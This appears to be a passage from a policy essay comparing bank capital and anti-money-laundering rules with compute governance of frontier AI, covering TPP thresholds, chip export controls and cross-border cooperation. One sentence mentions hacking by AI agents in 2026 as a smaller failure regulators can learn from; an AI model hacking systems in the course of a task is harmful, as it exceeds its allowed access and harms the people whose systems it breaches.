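Bank capital rules are a poor model for duties on different layers of the AI supply chain but a useful one for countries regulating the same layer. When a country raises its capital requirement during a lending boom, others can apply the increase to their own banks' loans there. Governments could similarly require their compute providers to apply the threshold of a foreign customer's home country if it is stricter, so that the customer could not avoid it by renting abroad.

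A regulator could also borrow from the leverage ratio, which limits how far a bank can benefit from its own optimistic estimates. It could treat all the chip-hours on a customer's bill as a single training run unless the customer showed otherwise. This would overstate the size of many runs, but a developer could no longer reduce its duties just by declaring a low figure.

On balance, anti-money-laundering and cloud rules are better templates than capital rules for connecting AI developers, compute providers and chip suppliers. Regulators could not use either set of rules to judge how dangerous an AI model is, and both would need a way to compare records that currently use different units.

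### No common unit

Financial regulators can express a bank's capital, an insurer's reserves and the collateral behind a swap in the same currency and add them up, though the underlying estimates may be poor. AI rules measure developers by total operations, clusters by operations per second and chips by total processing performance (TPP). In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used another measure, power, when it advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review.

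The thresholds look very different when converted into training time. TPP already includes the bit length of each operation, so the conversion has to divide by it:

operations per second = TPP × 10^12 ÷ bit length × share of the peak achieved

For the November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP, at 16 bits and 40% of the peak, the result is:

12,000,000 × 10^12 ÷ 16 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 operations per second

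At that speed, 10^25 operations take about 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 386 days. The calculation assumes that a developer uses all the capacity for one run, that the chips never stop and that nobody adds more. The table also shows the result if the developer uses 8-bit arithmetic throughout, with everything else unchanged.

| Computing capacity | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
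| 12 million TPP, 16-bit | About 1 year | About 10.6 years |
| 12 million TPP, 8-bit | About 6 months | About 5.3 years |
| Cluster of 10^20 operations per second | About 3 days | About 29 days |

Switching to 8 bits halves the time for the capacity measured in TPP. It doesn't change the time in the last row, because the cluster threshold in California's SB 1047 counted operations regardless of their bit length. The developer would need fewer chips to reach that threshold at 8 bits. Running at 20% of the peak instead of 40% would double every time in the table.

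At 16 bits, a cluster of 10^20 operations per second has a TPP of 1.6 billion, about 133 times the November threshold. The thresholds differ partly because BIS wants to stop restricted companies from getting much computing power for any purpose, while the cluster threshold was meant to identify places that could train a frontier model quickly. Setting both thresholds at the same level would serve one of these aims badly.

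A data centre operator that keeps a Chinese tenant below 12 million TPP can be fairly sure that the tenant isn't training a model of 10^26 operations using that data centre alone. But an American tenant may lawfully rent a hundred times as much, so compliance with the chip rule is weak evidence of whether the data centre hosts runs that a safety regulator would want to know about.

Regulators could keep different thresholds if companies recorded the quantities needed to convert between them: the type and number of chips, the hours of use and the bit length. BIS already receives some of this information. Suppliers using the exemption for American-owned recipients in five countries must file monthly reports giving the product, its TPP, the quantity and the recipient's ultimate parent, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The listed details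 do not include hours of use, which only the data centre's operator would know.

### Other differences from finance

The small number of companies makes supervision easier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies. Each type of equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A small team of inspectors could visit all of them.

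However, a regulator may hesitate to suspend one of three large cloud companies, while FINRA can expel one broker out of thousands. Having so few companies also makes it harder to learn whether a rule works. The British study of capital requirements compared well over 200 banks and branches, and a similar comparison isn't possible with half a dozen frontier developers.

Ownership across layers of the AI supply chain resembles ownership within financial groups, which supervisors can examine as a whole. But many ties between AI companies are contractual. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is below the 25% threshold at which American banks must identify a company's owners. A rule copied from banking would therefore treat Amazon as an independent observer, despite the large payments Anthropic owes it. An AI rule would need to count large purchase commitments as well as shares and votes.

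The possible harm is also different. Banks fail often enough for regulators to study the causes, and governments can replace lost deposits. The US government made money on its rescue of AIG. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, no payment can bring back the copies, so fining the developer afterwards is a weak substitute for checking the model before release.

Oversight of frontier AI may need to catch a larger share of violations than financial regulation does. Anti-money-laundering rules may be worthwhile even if they catch only a small share of criminal money, because they make crime more expensive. A system that found nine out of ten undeclared frontier runs could still miss the one that caused a disaster. Such a disaster remains hypothetical, though, and regulators can learn from smaller failures, such as the hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026.

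Measurement is less mature in AI than in banking, where auditors have long checked assets and debts. Ansari finds that international proposals for governing compute depend on tools that are not ready, including meters on chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. In one idea that Belfield describes, an auditor would send challenges to randomly chosen chips. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of a chip's work, but a late answer might mean that the chip was busy with an undeclared run.

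A first version of linked duties would not need such tools. Belfield's plan begins with developers notifying the government before large training runs, and later adds detailed reports on how data centres use their chips. Purchase records and cloud bills could already support those early steps, but they would not let the regulator confirm what a model can do. A bank supervisor faces a similar limit with an exotic derivative, but can at least examine the contract.

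In return for supervision, banks also get deposit insurance, which reassures their customers, and access to central bank loans in a crisis. Regulators can make both conditional on good behaviour, but AI developers receive no comparable benefit.

Belfield would use access to chips as the incentive. A government could let a developer acquire enough advanced chips for a frontier training run only if the developer accepted oversight. Under a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import such chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. Developers regularly need new chips, so the incentive would apply again with each generation of chips.

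The approach would not work equally well on every company. Google designs its own chips, so a government would also need some control over what manufacturers could make for Google. Belfield acknowledges that the approach would be less attractive if developers found much more efficient methods or could easily train models across scattered sites. Deposit insurance, by contrast, keeps its value when a bank finds a better way to lend.

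Finally, security and safety are harder to separate in AI than in finance. BIS says the November rule is "further aligning" controls on remote access with controls on physical shipments. This harmonises the controls, but the purpose is to keep computing power from particular countries. A&O Shearman reports that BIS will presume approval for the United Arab Emirates but still presumes refusal for most sales to China. Neither presumption depends on how carefully the customer trains its models.

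China is a member of both the Basel Committee and FATF, so those bodies can ask rivals to accept the same standards. A system designed to limit Chinese developers cannot offer China the same terms. Belfield's agreement could in principle offer them, because any country with certified rules could import chips, but the United States would have to be willing to supply China, whose access it now restricts.

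### Which duties need international agreement

The strongest evidence that some layers need more cooperation than others comes from Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* They examined nine areas of policy on data, computing power and models. For each, they considered four reasons for countries to cooperate:

- harm that crosses borders
- regulatory arbitrage
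- differences in governments' ability to regulate
- the need for national systems to work together.

The study found strong benefits from international action on compute-provider oversight, model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols and content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from). The benefits were lower or mixed for chip distribution, data privacy, data provenance and bias mitigation. The Centre for Future Generations, a partner in the study, concludes in its summary, *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, that governments should handle these areas nationally or with less international involvement.

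Compute providers and chips both supply the same training run, and one likely reason for the difference between them is that customers can move a rental more easily than a government can build a chip industry. If one country makes its data centres report large customers, those customers can rent in another, but advanced chips come from so few companies that one or two governments can restrict them without a worldwide agreement.

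Governments can also control rentals more flexibly than chip sales. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* notes that a government can adjust restrictions on rented computing power in real time, which it cannot do for a chip that has left the factory. Governments may therefore gain more from agreeing how to supervise rentals than from agreeing who may buy chips, a subject on which exporters and importers have opposing interests.

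The November rule shows that the two areas can be connected. The United States used its power over chip distribution to make data centres abroad check their customers, without first reaching an agreement with the host countries. A safety system could start quickly this way, but it would be fragile. Malaysia has no say in the threshold, and a future US administration could drop the checks or use them for another purpose.

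Dennis and colleagues' findings concern cooperation between countries. They support similar duties for compute providers in Malaysia and Virginia but leave open whether those providers should check what developers tell a regulator. The case for such checks depends on how reliable developers' reports are, and it would still apply if the developer, compute provider and chip supplier were all in the same country.

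Countries may not need identical laws to cooperate. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) uses the term "functional equivalence" for different institutions that achieve similar results. This approach could work well for compute records, since one government can check whether another's data centres record chips and hours. Equivalence is much harder to judge for model tests. In finance, European officials accepted American supervision of AIG as equivalent, but the American supervisors missed the danger in the AIG unit that mattered most.

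### Arguments for and against aligning duties

Supporters of harmonisation argue that a rule on one layer leaves companies too many ways around it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says developers have adapted their algorithms to the limits on chips, and that the grey market in chips is growing faster than regulators' ability to contain it. It predicts that any single control will fail and recommends governing "through layers", for instance by adding compute thresholds and controls on who can use finished models.

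More layers don't necessarily close the important gap, because a developer that learns to train a dangerous model with fewer operations may stay below every threshold at once. Britain's stricter capital requirements also leaked, but they kept most of their intended effect on the lending studied. A linked system could similarly be worth having if it made hidden training runs slower and more expensive, and if regulators did not mistake it for a complete record.

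Opponents object to the cost of customer checks, and anti-money-laundering rules give them reason to. For AI, the cost depends mainly on the threshold. If 100 customers worldwide rented enough computing power for a frontier run and each full check cost $500,000, the total would be $50 million, less than the estimated computing cost of a single run of 10^26 operations. A threshold near 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, would catch far smaller customers. Renting that many chips at $2 per chip-hour costs about $13 million a year, which many ordinary businesses can afford.

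Checks on only the largest customers would cost little compared with what those customers spend. Costs could rise if legislators lowered the threshold for checks whenever a smaller model caused concern, or if each country required the same facts in a different form. A common form would save money even if countries kept different thresholds.

Rules could also protect the largest companies from competition. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* argued that the AI Diffusion Rule was designed to favour Google, Microsoft and Amazon over foreign cloud companies. Large American providers could obtain a special status for importing chips, which smaller foreign rivals would struggle to match. Safety rules could have a similar effect if only companies with large legal departments can meet them.

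Heim and colleagues expect their proposal to have a limited effect on competition, because it covers only providers that can host very large runs and customers who spend tens of millions of dollars or more, though they leave a detailed analysis to others. Their argument is convincing for a duty to keep records, which gives the largest companies no exclusive right. It is less convincing for Belfield's plan, because a company without approval could not collect the chips it needed to compete.

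Privacy is the most serious objection to controls built into chips. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that such controls would at least create a government-mandated security weakness, and at worst let a government watch all AI work on the chips. It calls compute governance unsuitable for broad domestic regulation of frontier AI, though it accepts that rules on data centres can achieve some narrower goals.

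Providers already keep cloud bills and chip counts, which reveal much less than the contents of a computation. The objection is therefore much weaker against linked records than against a monitoring device in every chip. It still applies, though, because the timing and size of a run are business secrets. Heim and colleagues also warn that foreign governments might stop buying from American cloud companies that reported on their customers. Sending reports to the customer's own government could reduce this risk, but only if that government was willing to act on them.

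The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, notes that international coordination can also limit national sovereignty, reduce experiments with different rules and require long negotiations. These are good reasons to start with a few shared records and leave countries free to choose their own safety standards. Shared records also don't require a new world regulator. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked at the history of other international regimes and found both advantages and disadvantages in a central body.

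Common rules can also spread a common mistake, as Romano argued about bank capital. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* explains how this happens when a law relies on something easy to measure that stops matching the law's purpose. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. It soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned to use missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a full circle, which the treaty's wording allowed. The two countries did not agree on a better definition until 1979.

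Training compute could fail as a measure in a similar way if every country and every layer relied on it. Developers would have a strong reason to find ways to achieve the same capabilities with fewer counted operations, and every regulator would miss the same models. But a simple measure can still be better than a vague instruction. A speed limit catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but police can enforce it more consistently than a rule to drive safely.

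Linked duties reduce this danger because each layer can use a different measure. A chip supplier can count chips, a compute provider can count hours and a developer can test what the model does. A model that needs little training compute might pass the first two checks and still fail the third. The different units make records harder to compare, but they also make one mistake less likely to defeat every check.
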